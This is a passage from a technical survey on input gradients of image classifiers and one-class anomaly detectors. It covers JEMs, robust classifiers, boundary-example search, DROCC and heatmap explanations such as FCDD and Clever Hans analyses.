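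They then repeated the fooling-image test, starting from noise and changing the image until the classifier gave "car" a probability above 90%. The standard classifier's images were still unstructured noise. The robust classifier's images had some structure but were unrealistic, and the JEM's had visible parts of cars.

Better images didn't bring better anomaly detection, though. When Grathwohl and colleagues used the JEM's density to tell CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of house numbers, the AUC was 67%, compared with 93% for an ordinary classifier's confidence. Using the length of the JEM's input gradient, which should be small for typical images, gave 83%.

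The approach is still in use. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) describes how repeated Langevin steps tend to move any starting image towards what a JEM has learned to treat as probable. But according to *Joint Flow Matching* (2026), JEMs produce worse images than dedicated generators, and sampling remains a bottleneck. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) reports that later versions needed less computation to train and were more stable, but mostly kept the sampling loop. One way to avoid the loop is to train the classifier's gradient directly to remove noise from images, as diffusion models do. *EGC Image Generation and Classification via a Diffusion Energy Based Model* (2023) reports an ImageNet FID of 6.05 and an accuracy of 78.9% for this method.

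### Robust classifiers

Introspective networks and JEMs train the density on purpose. Robust classifiers acquire a useful gradient as a side effect. Their training minimises the loss on the worst small change $\delta$ to each image instead of the loss on the image itself:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

*Adversarial training* finds the worst change to an image by taking several gradient steps that raise the loss, pulling the image back whenever it moves more than $\epsilon$ from the original.

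*Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras et al., 2019) generates images from a robust classifier by raising the score of a chosen class, without smoothing, random shifts or a trained generator. Each starting image is drawn from a normal distribution fitted to real images of that class, so the broad colours and layout are in place before the first step.

On ImageNet, the images had an Inception score of 259.0, ahead of the 233.1 of BigGAN, then the leading GAN. Their FID was far worse, at 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which are likely to also raise the confidence of the network used to compute the Inception score. The FID is probably the fairer measure here. The classifier correctly classified only 45% of ImageNet photographs, so a network can be a weak classifier and still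 generate recognisable objects.

The images can also expose a shortcut, because the gradient adds whatever the classifier relies on. When Santurkar and colleagues used one kind of robust classifier to turn horses into zebras, the changes appeared in the background instead of on the animals. They warn that a network may learn little about the object itself if its task is too easy. This is a concern for one-class models because their training task is often easy.

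### Why robust training changes the gradient

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues proposed that standard classifiers rely on *non-robust features*, patterns that predict the label but that tiny changes can reverse. Suppose two patterns separate zebras from horses. Stripes have a strength of $+1$ in most zebras and $-1$ in most horses. A faint texture has a strength of $+0.01$ in every zebra and $-0.01$ in every horse. Because the texture is more reliable, a standard classifier might give it a weight of 100 and the stripes a weight of 1. Its gradient is then almost entirely texture, and following it produces something that looks like noise.

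If an attacker can change either pattern by 0.02, they can turn the zebra texture into the horse texture but can hardly affect the stripes. Adversarial training therefore pushes the texture's weight towards zero, leaving a gradient of stripes.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, give a geometric explanation. They assume that natural images lie on a *manifold*, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixel values. At any image, the gradient has a part along the surface, which leads to other natural images, and a part at right angles to it, $\nabla_{\text{off}} f$, which leads away from them. For a small random change $u$, the score changes by about $\nabla f \cdot u$, so

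$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\big(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\big(f(x+u)-f(x)\big)^2} \;\approx\; \frac{\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2},$$

where $u_{\text{off}}$ is the part of the change that leaves the surface. If a model hardly reacts to changes that leave the surface, its gradient must lie almost entirely along it.

For very small changes the two properties are the same, so the theorem doesn't explain why robust training produces either of them. Srinivas and colleagues hypothesize that robust training reduces sensitivity mostly in directions that leave the surface. It discourages sensitivity in every direction equally, but the model has to stay sensitive along the surface to classify the training images, which lie there. Their experiments on three kinds of robust training support this hypothesis. The less sensitive a model was to changes that moved an image off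 the surface, the more its gradients resembled those of a generative model. However, excessive robustness harmed both the gradients and the accuracy.

The two explanations overlap but are not identical. A texture that differs reliably between zebras and horses is a property of real images, so changing an image's texture in this way need not move it off the surface, although the surface is very narrow in that direction.

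Srinivas and colleagues also prove that the best possible classifier's gradient contains only the *signal*, the parts of an image that carry information about the label. If the classes are cats and dogs, the signal excludes the background. A one-class model has no second class to determine what counts as signal. In an introspective network, the first negative examples are noise, so any regularity in the training images, including in the background, helps to distinguish them from the negatives. This may be why such networks can generate whole images.

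Robust classifiers also keep more information about the image. In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a GAN generator to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from a classifier's logits alone. They did this for a standard ResNet-152 and a robust one. Four people compared the reconstructions of 64 images with the originals and chose the robust network's version 76.5% of the time. An automatic measure of visual difference from the originals was also lower for the robust network (0.314, against 0.376 for the standard one). Earlier reconstructions from robust networks had followed the input gradient, so they couldn't show whether those networks had better gradients or kept more information. The trained generator doesn't use the gradient, so its results show that the robust network's logits themselves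 hold more information.

### How far robustness goes

Gradients from robust classifiers are now a standard tool. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses robust ImageNet networks to keep its edits close to natural images, and *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* uses a robust classifier to guide images towards a chosen class. The second paper argues that these gradients are hard to change arbitrarily because the training loss depends on them. This is true of the gradient of the class probability but not of a single logit, because adding the same function of the input to every logit changes each logit's gradient without changing the standard or robust loss.

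In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measured how far the images that a classifier confidently assigns to a class still are from real photographs. They started from many random-noise images, used gradient ascent until a CIFAR-10 classifier was more than 90% confident of a class, and estimated how many dimensions the resulting images filled. For a standard classifier, they filled about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions. Real photographs of a class filled about 10 by the same measure, or 20 by another. The large number partly reflects the starting noise, since each run began from different noise and stopped once the classifier was confident. It therefore also shows that the classifier became confident while almost all of the noise was still there.

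CLIP did no better, as the set of images it matched to "a photo of a bedroom" had as many dimensions as the set it matched to a string of random letters. This helps explain why Direct Ascent Synthesis needs such strong priors. Across 18 networks, the image sets of the more robust ones had fewer dimensions, but even those of the most robust networks had far more than photographs do. Only their lowest-dimensional classes produced images that began to look right to people.

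Adversarial training and joint energy-based training seem to fix different faults. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) compared the energies (negative log densities, up to a constant) that models trained each way assign to different kinds of image. Adversarial training made the energies of real and adversarially altered images almost indistinguishable, while joint energy-based training brought the energies of generated images much closer to those of real ones. This suggests combining the two methods.

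*Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a classifier whose gradient produces realistic images. It builds on Yin, Li and Rohde's *Learning Energy-Based Models with Adversarial Training*, which showed that adversarial training with two classes, real and not real, can produce a generator. The new method first trains a robust classifier. It then takes unrelated photographs, changes them along the gradient so that the network scores them as more real, and trains the network to distinguish the results from real images. This is in effect the introspective loop of 2017 with a better starting point, and it replaces JEM's unstable Langevin sampling. None of the paper's training runs diverged.

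The table gives their comparison on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. SADA-JEM is a later, more stable version of JEM. The step count is the number of gradient steps used to make each negative during training.

| Training method | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEM | 92.9% | 40.5% | 38.4 |
| SADA-JEM | 95.5% | 31.9% | 9.4 |
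| Adversarial training only | 92.4% | 75.7% | 28.4 |
| Combined, 40 steps | 91.9% | 75.8% | 9.1 |
| Combined, 50 steps | 90.7% | 74.7% | 7.6 |

On ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, improved the most. With adversarial training alone, its best FID was 44.5, reached with no gradient steps, so following its gradient apparently only made the starting photographs worse. After the second stage, its FID was 3.29, about the same as the 3.30 of VAR-d16, a dedicated generator with 50% more weights. Larger dedicated generators still do better, with a best FID of 1.73 in the paper's comparison. The ConvNeXt's accuracy fell from 78.3% to 75.8%.

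Robustness alone is therefore not enough to make a classifier generate realistic images, and with an unsuitable network it may give almost no ability to generate. The improvement came from training the classifier against the images its gradient produces, which was also the difference between the two face networks in 2017.

Some of the images' quality comes from the starting photographs, which already contain natural textures and lighting. Starting from pure noise also works, but less well. The method learns only the *support* of the data, the region in which real images occur, and not how common each image is within it. This is a limitation for a generator, but it is close to the goal of a one-class model such as SVDD, which was designed to find the boundary of the normal data.

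But better image generation again did not bring better detection. Yin and colleagues compared their model with RATIO, a 2020 method that trains a robust classifier to be unsure about unrelated images, even after an attacker has altered them to raise its confidence. RATIO generated much worse images, with an FID of 22.0 on CIFAR-10, but was generally better than their model at detecting unrelated images.

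## Generating examples at the boundary of a one-class model

A generator should produce typical members of the normal class, but a detector rarely misclassifies those. *LLM as an Algorithmist* (2025), which describes a way to make artificial anomalies for training detectors, reports that most detection errors involve anomalies close to the decision boundary. One can search directly for images near this boundary using only a trained model, its input gradient and a threshold.

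### From feature deviations to pixels

The input gradient of Deep SVDD's score is $2\,J^{\top}(\phi - c)$, where $J$, the *Jacobian*, is the table of feature derivatives. For a single pixel $x_j$, this works out as

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_j} = \sum_k 2\,(\phi_k - c_k)\,\frac{\partial \phi_k}{\partial x_j}.$$

The gradient is the sum of the features' derivatives, each multiplied by twice that feature's deviation from the centre. A feature above its central value adds its pattern to the gradient, one below subtracts its pattern, and one at that value contributes nothing. If the model scores an image as perfectly normal, every feature matches the centre, so the gradient is zero at every pixel and the picture is blank, however much the model has learned about the image.

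The gradient is also small near the centre, because the deviations are small there. Dividing the gradient by its length keeps the steps the same size, but this doesn't work at the centre, where the gradient is zero and has no direction.

### Searching for the threshold

The search for a boundary example has four steps:

1. Choose a threshold $\tau$ and a starting image.
2. If the image's score is above $\tau$, subtract a small multiple of the gradient. If it is below, add one.
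3. Repeat until the score crosses $\tau$.
4. Take the last two images, which lie on opposite sides of the threshold, and try the point halfway between them. Keep the half that still contains the crossing, and continue until the score is close enough to $\tau$.

The fourth step is a *line search*. It needs only forward passes, and ten halvings shrink the interval about a thousandfold. The same idea works without access to the gradient. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes an attack called HopSkipJump, which combines a binary search with a sampling-based estimate of the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Any image prior used in the search, such as blurring, has to be applied before the line search because it changes the score.

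The starting image affects what the result can show. A search that starts from a normal photograph finds a change that makes the model reject the photograph. One that starts from an anomaly finds a change that makes the model accept it, which is the idea behind counterfactuals for anomaly detectors. A search that starts from noise will probably end at noise that the model accepts, for the same reason that ordinary classifiers accept fooling images.

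The version of Deep SVDD that learns its radius also provides a real example at the boundary. Its setting $\nu$ limits the share of training images outside the ball, and Ruff and colleagues prove that the best radius shrinks until the share outside reaches this limit. With 5,000 training images and $\nu = 0.1$, 500 images end up outside and the 501st farthest from the center lies exactly on the sphere. In practice this is only approximate, because the program updates the radius once every five passes through the data. A developer can still compare this image with the generated ones.

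When a gradient search finds an image at the boundary, the distance to that image is an upper bound on the starting image's distance from the boundary, but there may be a closer boundary example in another direction. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) uses adversarial examples to get the same kind of bound.

A failed gradient search does not prove that no suitable image exists. In *BOSS*, Alkhouri, Velasquez and Atia (2021) study the general problem of finding an input that is close to a given image and for which a network's output is close to a given target. They prove that this problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

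### A search with five pixels

The five-pixel layer shows both a success and a failure. Its filter is $(1, 2, -1)$ with a stride of two, and the image $(1, 0, 2, 1, 1)$ gives the features $(0, 3)$ after the ReLU. Suppose the centre is $(1, 2)$, the score is the squared distance from the features to the centre, and the threshold is 1.25. The features deviate from the centre by $(-1, 1)$, so the score is 2 and the model rejects the image.

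The first unit is inactive, so the ReLU mask removes its deviation. The second deviation passes through, and the gradient is

$$2\,W^{\top}\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix} = (0,\; 0,\; 2,\; 4,\; -2),$$

which is twice the filter, placed over the last three pixels. Subtracting 0.1 times this gradient takes away 0.2 copies of the filter and lowers the score to 1.04. This is below the threshold, so the line search goes back and halves the interval.

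| Copies of the filter subtracted | Features | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 3) | 2 |
| 0.2 | (0, 1.8) | 1.04 |
| 0.1 | (0, 2.4) | 1.16 |
| 0.05 | (0, 2.7) | 1.49 |
| 0.075 | (0, 2.55) | 1.30 |
| 1/12 (the limit) | (0, 2.5) | 1.25 |

The boundary example is $(1,\, 0,\, 23/12,\, 10/12,\, 13/12)$. In this small case it is also the nearest one.

With a threshold of 0.5, the search would fail. The first feature stays at 0, one unit from its central value, so it always adds 1 to the score. Once the search has subtracted a sixth of a filter copy, the second feature reaches 2 and the gradient becomes zero. The score is then 1, and no further step can lower it. Yet the model does accept some images at this threshold, such as $(3, 0, 2, 0.5, 1)$, which has the features $(1, 2)$ and a score of 0. The gradient is zero there too, so you need the score to tell whether a zero gradient means that the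 image is perfectly normal or that the search is stuck.

The CIFAR-10 network that Ruff and colleagues used avoids this problem because its leaky ReLU passes a tenth of the derivative through inactive units. In the five-pixel example, this changes the gradient to $(-0.22, -0.44, 2.22, 4, -2)$. Gradient descent now also brightens the first two pixels, and after enough steps the first unit becomes active.

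### Whose boundary it is

The search finds the edge of the model's ball, which may not match the edge of the normal data. *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023) points out that Deep SVDD's training pulls features towards the centre but doesn't spread them evenly through the ball. Large parts of the ball can therefore be empty, and a boundary example may have features unlike those of any normal image. The ball may also be in the wrong place. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) criticises Deep SVDD for setting its centre and radius by rules of thumb, and gives an example in which the resulting ball is clearly misplaced.

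*Rethinking Structural Anomaly Detection* (2026) raises a more basic objection. If normal images lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels, that surface has no interior. Any boundary that encloses it must also enclose regions with no normal data, so the paper proposes measuring an image's distance from the surface instead. This objection to the detector seems right, but it is also a good reason to generate boundary examples, because a developer would want to find the wrongly accepted images in those regions.

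### Collapse

The search also depends on the features varying from image to image. Deep SVDD trains a network to map normal images close to the centre, and the easiest way to do that is to map every image to the centre. Ruff and colleagues call this *hypersphere collapse*. In a collapsed network, the scores, deviations and radius are all zero. The Jacobian is also zero because no pixel affects any feature, so the search has no gradient to follow and images at the boundary show nothing about what the network has learned.

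Bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its outputs, make collapse easy. If all the weights in the five-pixel layer were zero and its biases were 1 and 2, it would give the features $(1, 2)$ for every image, which match the centre. Without biases, zero weights give the features $(0, 0)$, and every image has a score of 5. Because training lowers the scores, it then tends to avoid zero weights.

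Ruff and colleagues therefore remove all biases and fix the centre somewhere other than the output of a network with zero weights. They also avoid activation functions with a non-zero upper or lower limit, such as the sigmoid, which levels off at 1. A large weight on an input that is always positive would keep a sigmoid unit near 1 for every image, and the next layer could use that constant as a bias.

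These rules remove the simplest ways the network can collapse, but it could still give nearly the same features to every image it is likely to receive. Goyal and colleagues argue that such rules are often insufficient in practice and cite Deep SVDD's weak results on CIFAR-10. Weak results don't prove collapse, since a network's features can vary and still be useless. A more direct check is to feed in unrelated images and measure how much the features vary.

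*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) describes how to prevent collapse as a recurring question in deep one-class classification. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) proposes adding a standard classification loss based on injected noise, which lets the network keep its biases and bounded activations. Outlier exposure also prevents a complete collapse, because the hypersphere classifier's penalty becomes infinite for an outlier at the centre.

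### DROCC, line by line

DROCC (Goyal et al., 2020) prevents collapse by generating anomalies during training. A network that gives every image the same output can't separate these anomalies from the normal images. The method assumes that normal data lies on a low-dimensional surface and that the training set covers this surface well. Most points a short distance from a training image should then be anomalous.

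The network $f$ gives each input a single number, which is positive for "normal" and negative for "anomalous". Training goes as follows:

1. For an initial period, train the network only to label the normal images as normal.
2. For each normal image $x$ in a batch, draw Gaussian noise $h$ of the same shape. The search starts at $x + h$.
3. Compute the loss $\ell(f(x+h), -1)$, which is large if the network fails to label $x + h$ as anomalous.
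4. Take a step of length $\eta$ in the direction that raises this loss fastest:

$$h \leftarrow h + \eta\,\frac{\nabla_h \ell}{\|\nabla_h \ell\|}.$$

5. Project the result onto a shell around $x$. If $h$ is shorter than a radius $r$, stretch it to $r$. If it is longer than $\gamma r$, shorten it to $\gamma r$. The usual choice is $\gamma = 2$, so the shell extends from $r$ to $2r$.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 a fixed number of times.
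7. Update the weights so that the network labels $x$ as normal and $x + h$ as anomalous, then go on to the next batch at step 2.

With DROCC's loss, $\ell = \log(1 + e^{f})$, the gradient of the loss is a positive number times the gradient of $f$, and step 4 divides this gradient by its length. Each gradient step therefore moves the point in the direction that increases $f$ fastest, towards inputs that the network scores as more normal, and the search doesn't stop when the point crosses the boundary. The weight update then moves the boundary, ideally to somewhere between $x$ and $x + h$.

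The original definition of the shell also required each generated point to be at least $r$ away from every other training image. Goyal and colleagues dropped this condition because checking it takes too much computation. A generated "anomaly" could therefore be a normal image, although they found that this didn't happen in practice. As a precaution, the method can give the generated points half the weight of the real images.

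For images, they set $\gamma$ to 1, so every generated point lies at exactly distance $r$. The best radius for the CIFAR-10 classes ranged from 8 to 40. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so these radii correspond to a typical change of 0.14 to 0.72 standard deviations per value. If the direction of the change is mostly random, the generated anomalies are photographs with light to heavy grain.

The direction of $h$ may well be mostly random. The CIFAR-10 settings give a step length of 0.001 for nine of the ten classes, so a hundred steps can move a point by at most 0.1, while the radius is at least 8. Unless the search takes thousands of steps, $h$ keeps almost the same direction as the original noise.

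### How well DROCC works

To test how much the gradient contributes, Goyal and colleagues replaced the search with random points at the same distance. The table gives the AUC on CIFAR-10 for five classes and the average over all ten.

| Normal class | Deep SVDD | DROCC, random points | DROCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 61.7% | 79.7% | 81.7% |
| Cat | 59.1% | 67.3% | 67.1% |
| Deer | 60.9% | 56.1% | 73.6% |
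| Frog | 67.7% | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Horse | 67.3% | 62.1% | 71.4% |
| Average of ten | 64.8% | 69.3% | 74.2% |

Almost half of the average improvement over Deep SVDD came without any gradient search. Random points did as well as the search for cats, frogs and ships. The search raised the score for deer by more than 17 points, which is surprising if it hardly moved the random points. But a network's output can change a lot when its input changes slightly in the right direction, so even a short search could matter.

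On ten ImageNet classes, DROCC did better than Deep SVDD on all but golf balls. But for birds and deer in CIFAR-10, simply comparing each test image with its nearest neighbour in the training set gave a higher AUC than DROCC. GEOM, which trains a network to recognise how an image has been flipped or rotated, averaged 86.0%. DROCC did better than GEOM only after the researchers flipped and rotated the photographs, which makes GEOM's task ambiguous. Both methods scored well below the 95.9% that the hypersphere classifier reached with outlier exposure.

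The method's main weakness is its sensitivity to the radius. A radius that is too large gives a loose boundary, so the model accepts too many anomalies, while one that is too small makes the network overfit or hard to train. Goyal and colleagues call the right choice very critical, and they tuned the radius separately for each class. Tuning it well presumably requires some known anomalies, which the user of a one-class model may not have.

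Later comparisons were less favourable. *Multi-Class Anomaly Detection* (2021) tested DROCC and Deep SVDD with several classes counted as normal at once. In one group of tests, DROCC's AUC ranged from 35% to 73%, so it sometimes did worse than guessing. The comparison used a common radius setting instead of tuning it for each class, which may have put DROCC at a disadvantage. *OMASGAN* (Dionelis, Yaghoobi and Tsaftaris, 2021) reports an average of 85% on CIFAR-10 for its own method, ahead of DROCC. It also objects that DROCC "does not find the distribution boundary", which is correct as a description of DROCC's search.

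A variant called DROCC-LF uses the input gradient in another way. It applies when some real anomalies are available, and it weights each pixel by the size of its derivative when measuring the distance $d$ from $x$ to a generated point $x'$:

$$d(x, x')^2 = \sum_j \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\right| \,(x'_j - x_j)^2.$$

A generated point now counts as far from $x$ only if it differs in pixels that affect the output. This helped with the half-masked zeros, which an ordinary classifier had handled poorly. At the same limit on false alarms, combining plain DROCC with the real anomalies raised the share of genuine zeros recognised from 54% to 98.2%, and DROCC-LF reached 99.4%. Neither was trained on half-masked zeros, so generated anomalies can correct a fault that the developers' own examples don't cover.

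### Would DROCC's gradient draw the normal class?

DROCC alternates between using gradients to search for difficult inputs and training on those inputs, as adversarial training does. Robust classifiers have input gradients that look more like real objects, so DROCC's gradients might look more like the normal class than Deep SVDD's do. This is an inference that Goyal and colleagues didn't test. They designed the generated points for training, and they plot such points for two-dimensional data but show no generated images.

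Adversarial training keeps the label of an altered image the same, so the network learns to ignore the change, whereas DROCC flips the label, so the network learns to react to it. In this respect DROCC is more like the introspective networks, which also learned to reject images that their own gradient had altered. But introspective networks changed their images until the classifier accepted them, while DROCC keeps its points at a fixed distance from a photograph.

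If those points are mostly grainy photographs, the network may learn little more than to detect grain. Following its gradient would then tend to remove noise from a picture of a deer but could not generate a deer. One could test this by training DROCC and Deep SVDD on the same class with the same architecture, then following both gradients from the same starting images.

### The same search in feature space

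Several later methods search among a network's features instead of the input's pixels. *Open World Classification with Adaptive Negative Samples* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied DROCC's search to text. Because words are discrete and can't be changed by small amounts, the method changes the features that the language model BERT computes for a sentence. It trains a separate detector for each known category.

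They also give a better reason for the choice of radius. If the features have covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the average distance between two random examples is at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma}$, where the trace $\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma$ is the sum of the features' variances. They chose the shell so that this distance falls inside it, and found that the exact radius made little difference. For CIFAR-10 images scaled to unit variance, the bound is about 78. Goyal and colleagues had estimated the average distance as $\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ pixel values, which is about 55 for these images, and recommended a radius of around half that.

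*A Unified Anomaly Synthesis Strategy with Gradient Ascent for Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2024) applies the same sequence of Gaussian noise, gradient ascent and projection to the features of factory photographs. It argues that noise without the gradient produces anomalies in no particular direction, which makes training ineffective.

A point in feature space has to be decoded into an image before a person can see what it represents. *BOOD* (2025) adds this step for an ordinary multi-class classifier. It starts from features near a boundary and follows the gradient until the predicted class changes. It then takes a few more steps and decodes the result into an image. The decoder makes the image look natural, but it may also add details that did not help change the prediction.

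### Training a separate network to find the boundary

A GAN's generator normally learns to imitate the real data. Ngo, Kou and colleagues, in *Fence GAN* (2019), changed its target so that it would surround the data instead. Their generator $G$ minimises the average of

$$\log\big|\alpha - D(G(z))\big|,$$

where $D$ is the discriminator's score between 0 and 1 and $\alpha$ is a chosen value in between. A second term pushes the generated images away from their common average, so that they don't all gather at one part of the boundary. The discriminator then serves as the anomaly detector.

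With well-chosen settings, this produced a tight ring around a cloud of points in two dimensions. Other settings produced a loose ring or a single clump. On CIFAR-10 the generated images didn't reach their target. With ships as the anomaly and $\alpha = 0.5$, their scores spread across the whole range from 0 to 1. The loss may contribute to this, because its slope grows without limit as the score approaches $\alpha$, so a step of ordinary size can overshoot. Detection still worked reasonably well, with an AUC of at least 60% for every class, so a method can improve a detector without producing boundary examples.

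In *G2D*, Pourreza, Mohammadi and colleagues generate near-normal images with a GAN that hasn't finished training. They save the generator after every pass through the normal data. Early versions produce images unlike the normal class, and later ones produce images with the right texture but the wrong content. They then train an ordinary classifier to tell these images from the real ones. The approach is simple, but how close an image comes to the boundary depends on when they saved the generator, and they don't use a score to control this.

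*OCGAN* (Perera, Nallapati and Xiang, 2019) does use a gradient search, but for the opposite purpose. Its model compresses an image into a code and reconstructs it, and a poor reconstruction marks an anomaly. This fails if some codes produce images from outside the normal class. A model trained on the digit 8, for example, could also reconstruct a 1 well. To find such codes, training starts from random ones and takes five gradient steps towards codes whose images an auxiliary classifier rejects. It then trains the generator to produce normal images from those codes.

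Some of these searches turned one recognisable digit into another, such as a 2 into a 7, and others changed almost nothing. The digits probably look clean mostly because of the trained generator. The search raised the average AUC on handwritten digits only from 97.1% to 97.5%, and the full method reached 65.7% on CIFAR-10, about the same as Deep SVDD.

*Boundary of Distribution Support Generator (BDSG)* (Dionelis, Yaghoobi and Tsaftaris, 2021) uses two networks. An invertible network first learns the density of the normal data. A second generator then learns to produce points where this density is low but a training example is still nearby, with a further term to spread the points out. In a two-dimensional test with a known density, 80% of the generated points fell within the intended band. This check can't be done for photographs because their true density is unknown. *OMASGAN*, from the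 same team, replaces the density with a GAN's measure of the difference between two sets of images, and retrains the detector on the generated examples. With nine CIFAR-10 classes as normal and one as anomalous, this raised the AUC from 57% to 71%.

All of these methods build a new detector or generator, so their images don't show where an existing one-class model's boundary lies. The method of Alkhouri and colleagues comes closer to doing this because it keeps the inspected classifier fixed. For each reference image, it trains a small generator from scratch with two aims: the output should look like the reference, and the classifier should give two chosen classes a probability of 0.5 each. The weight on the second aim rises or falls depending on how far the classifier's output is from that target.

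The same method should work for Deep SVDD if the second aim becomes $s(x) = \tau$. The gradient would still pass from the 128 feature deviations back through the one-class model to the pixels, but it would then continue into the generator's weights. The generator would also act as an image prior, so the result might look smoother than one found by searching over pixels directly.

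## What generated images have revealed about one-class models

A heatmap colours each part of an image by how much it contributed to the anomaly score, whereas a generated image shows what the model would classify as normal instead. In *Reimagining Anomalies* (2024), Liznerski and colleagues noted that research on explaining image anomaly detectors had concentrated on heatmaps. They knew of no earlier work that generated *counterfactuals* for these detectors, which in this setting are anomalies changed just enough for the detector to classify them as normal.

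### Heatmaps from the gradient and from the model itself

The simplest heatmap is the input gradient, which has worked poorly for one-class models. In *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, Liznerski and colleagues computed it for hypersphere classifiers and got mostly "centered blobs", which they judged not useful for explanation. They blurred the gradients before displaying them, which may partly explain the blobs. Pixels near the centre of an image also feed into more of a convolutional network's units than pixels at the edge do, whatever the image contains.

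Their alternative, *fully convolutional data description* (FCDD), is a detector whose output is itself a heatmap. It leaves out the fully connected layers that normally reduce an image to a list of features, so the network ends in a small grid of numbers, each of which depends only on its own receptive field. FCDD applies the hypersphere classifier's pseudo-Huber loss to each number separately and sums the results to get the image's anomaly score. If four of the numbers are 0, 0, 0.5 and 3, their scores are 0, 0, 0.12 and 2.16, so the last accounts for 95% of their total. A transposed convolution with a fixed, bell-shaped filter enlarges the grid to the size of the image.

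The restriction reduces accuracy only slightly. On CIFAR-10, FCDD's AUC was 95%, compared with 96% for the hypersphere classifier. On ImageNet, it was 94%, compared with 97%. The map is exact for the grid cells but only approximate about which pixels inside a receptive field mattered. On factory photographs with hand-drawn outlines of the defects, the AUC for picking out defective pixels fell from 88% to 75% as the receptive field grew from 53 pixels wide to the full image.

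Some of the maps were informative. In a model trained on acorns as the normal class, green and brown areas tended to score as normal, while a red barn and white snow scored as anomalous. A green caterpillar also scored as anomalous, so colour alone did not determine the score.

### Horses and watermarks

About a fifth of the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC, a collection of labelled photographs, have a watermark in the lower left corner. Lapuschkin and colleagues had shown that an ordinary classifier recognised horses by this mark and failed without it. Liznerski's team tested whether FCDD, a one-class model, would learn the same shortcut. They reversed the usual roles, using ImageNet photographs as the normal data and horses as the anomalies that FCDD learned to reject.

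They treated horses as the anomalies rather than the normal class because FCDD's map lights up only where something raises the anomaly score. If horses were normal, a watermark that made an image seem more normal would leave its corner as dark as ordinary grass. With horses as the anomalies, the horse itself should light up, and if anything else does, the model may be relying on a spurious feature such as the watermark.

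In some photographs, the heatmap highlighted the watermark but not the horse. Bars, grids and fences also scored highly, since many of the horses were jumping over bars or standing in fenced areas. The evidence consists of example heatmaps, with no scores measured after removing the watermark, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the model relied on these features.

The experiment is weaker evidence about one-class models in normal use, because this model was given horses as labelled anomalies, which made its task close to ordinary two-class classification. The result shows that the hypersphere loss doesn't prevent such shortcuts, but not that a model trained on horses as the normal class would rely on the watermark. Deep SVDD probably wouldn't, because the mark is on only a fifth of the images and so isn't a feature that normal images share.

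### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Sohn and colleagues got more readable maps by refining the gradient. One of their methods, *integrated gradients*, adds up the gradients at many points between a blank image and the real one. On photographs of cats and dogs, the maps for their best detector highlighted meaningful regions such as dogs' faces. The maps for another detector, which works by recognising how far a photograph has been rotated, sometimes highlighted a human face in the background, perhaps because a face helps show which way up a picture is. This would be hard to tell from its AUC, which was 86.1%, compared with 89.6% for the best detector.

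Researchers call this a *Clever Hans effect*, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's gestures. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, looked for it in three kinds of detector. They used *layer-wise relevance propagation*, a backward pass that hands down shares of the score instead of derivatives. If unit $k$ holds a share $S_k$ of the score, the unit $j$ below it receives

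$$S_k \cdot \frac{c_{jk}}{\sum_i c_{ik}},$$

where $c_{jk}$ is the lower unit's contribution to unit $k$, its activity times the weight between them. If two lower units contributed 2 and 1 to a unit with a share of 6, they receive 4 and 2.

The researchers applied this to MVTec-AD, the collection of factory photographs with outlined defects. Their deep one-class model measured distances in the features of a pretrained VGG-16. For an open zipper, the model's map mostly highlighted the border between the fabric and the white background. An autoencoder, which scores images by how badly it reconstructs them, gave a contaminated bottle a high score because of fine details near the rim and mostly ignored the large contamination in the middle. A density model that compared raw pixels responded more to the grain of a piece of wood than to the small holes in it.

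Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these faults to the detectors' structure, not the data. In high dimensions, for example, an image is almost equally far from every training image, so the density model ends up measuring the distance from the average image. Every piece of wood differs from the average piece in its grain, and more photographs wouldn't change that. The deep model's weakness is that a network trained to classify objects learns to ignore some kinds of variation, which may include the kinds a defect produces.

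The "Clever Hans score" measures the effect by subtracting the similarity between heatmap and outlined defect from the detector's AUC. For zippers, the deep model's AUC was 92.4% and the similarity only 17.5%, which gives a score of 74.9. A coarse map can raise the score even when the detector uses the right part of the image. If a map is spread evenly over an area that contains the defect and is four times as large, the cosine similarity is 50%, so even a perfect detector would get a score of 50. Some of the 74.9 may therefore come from the map and not the model.

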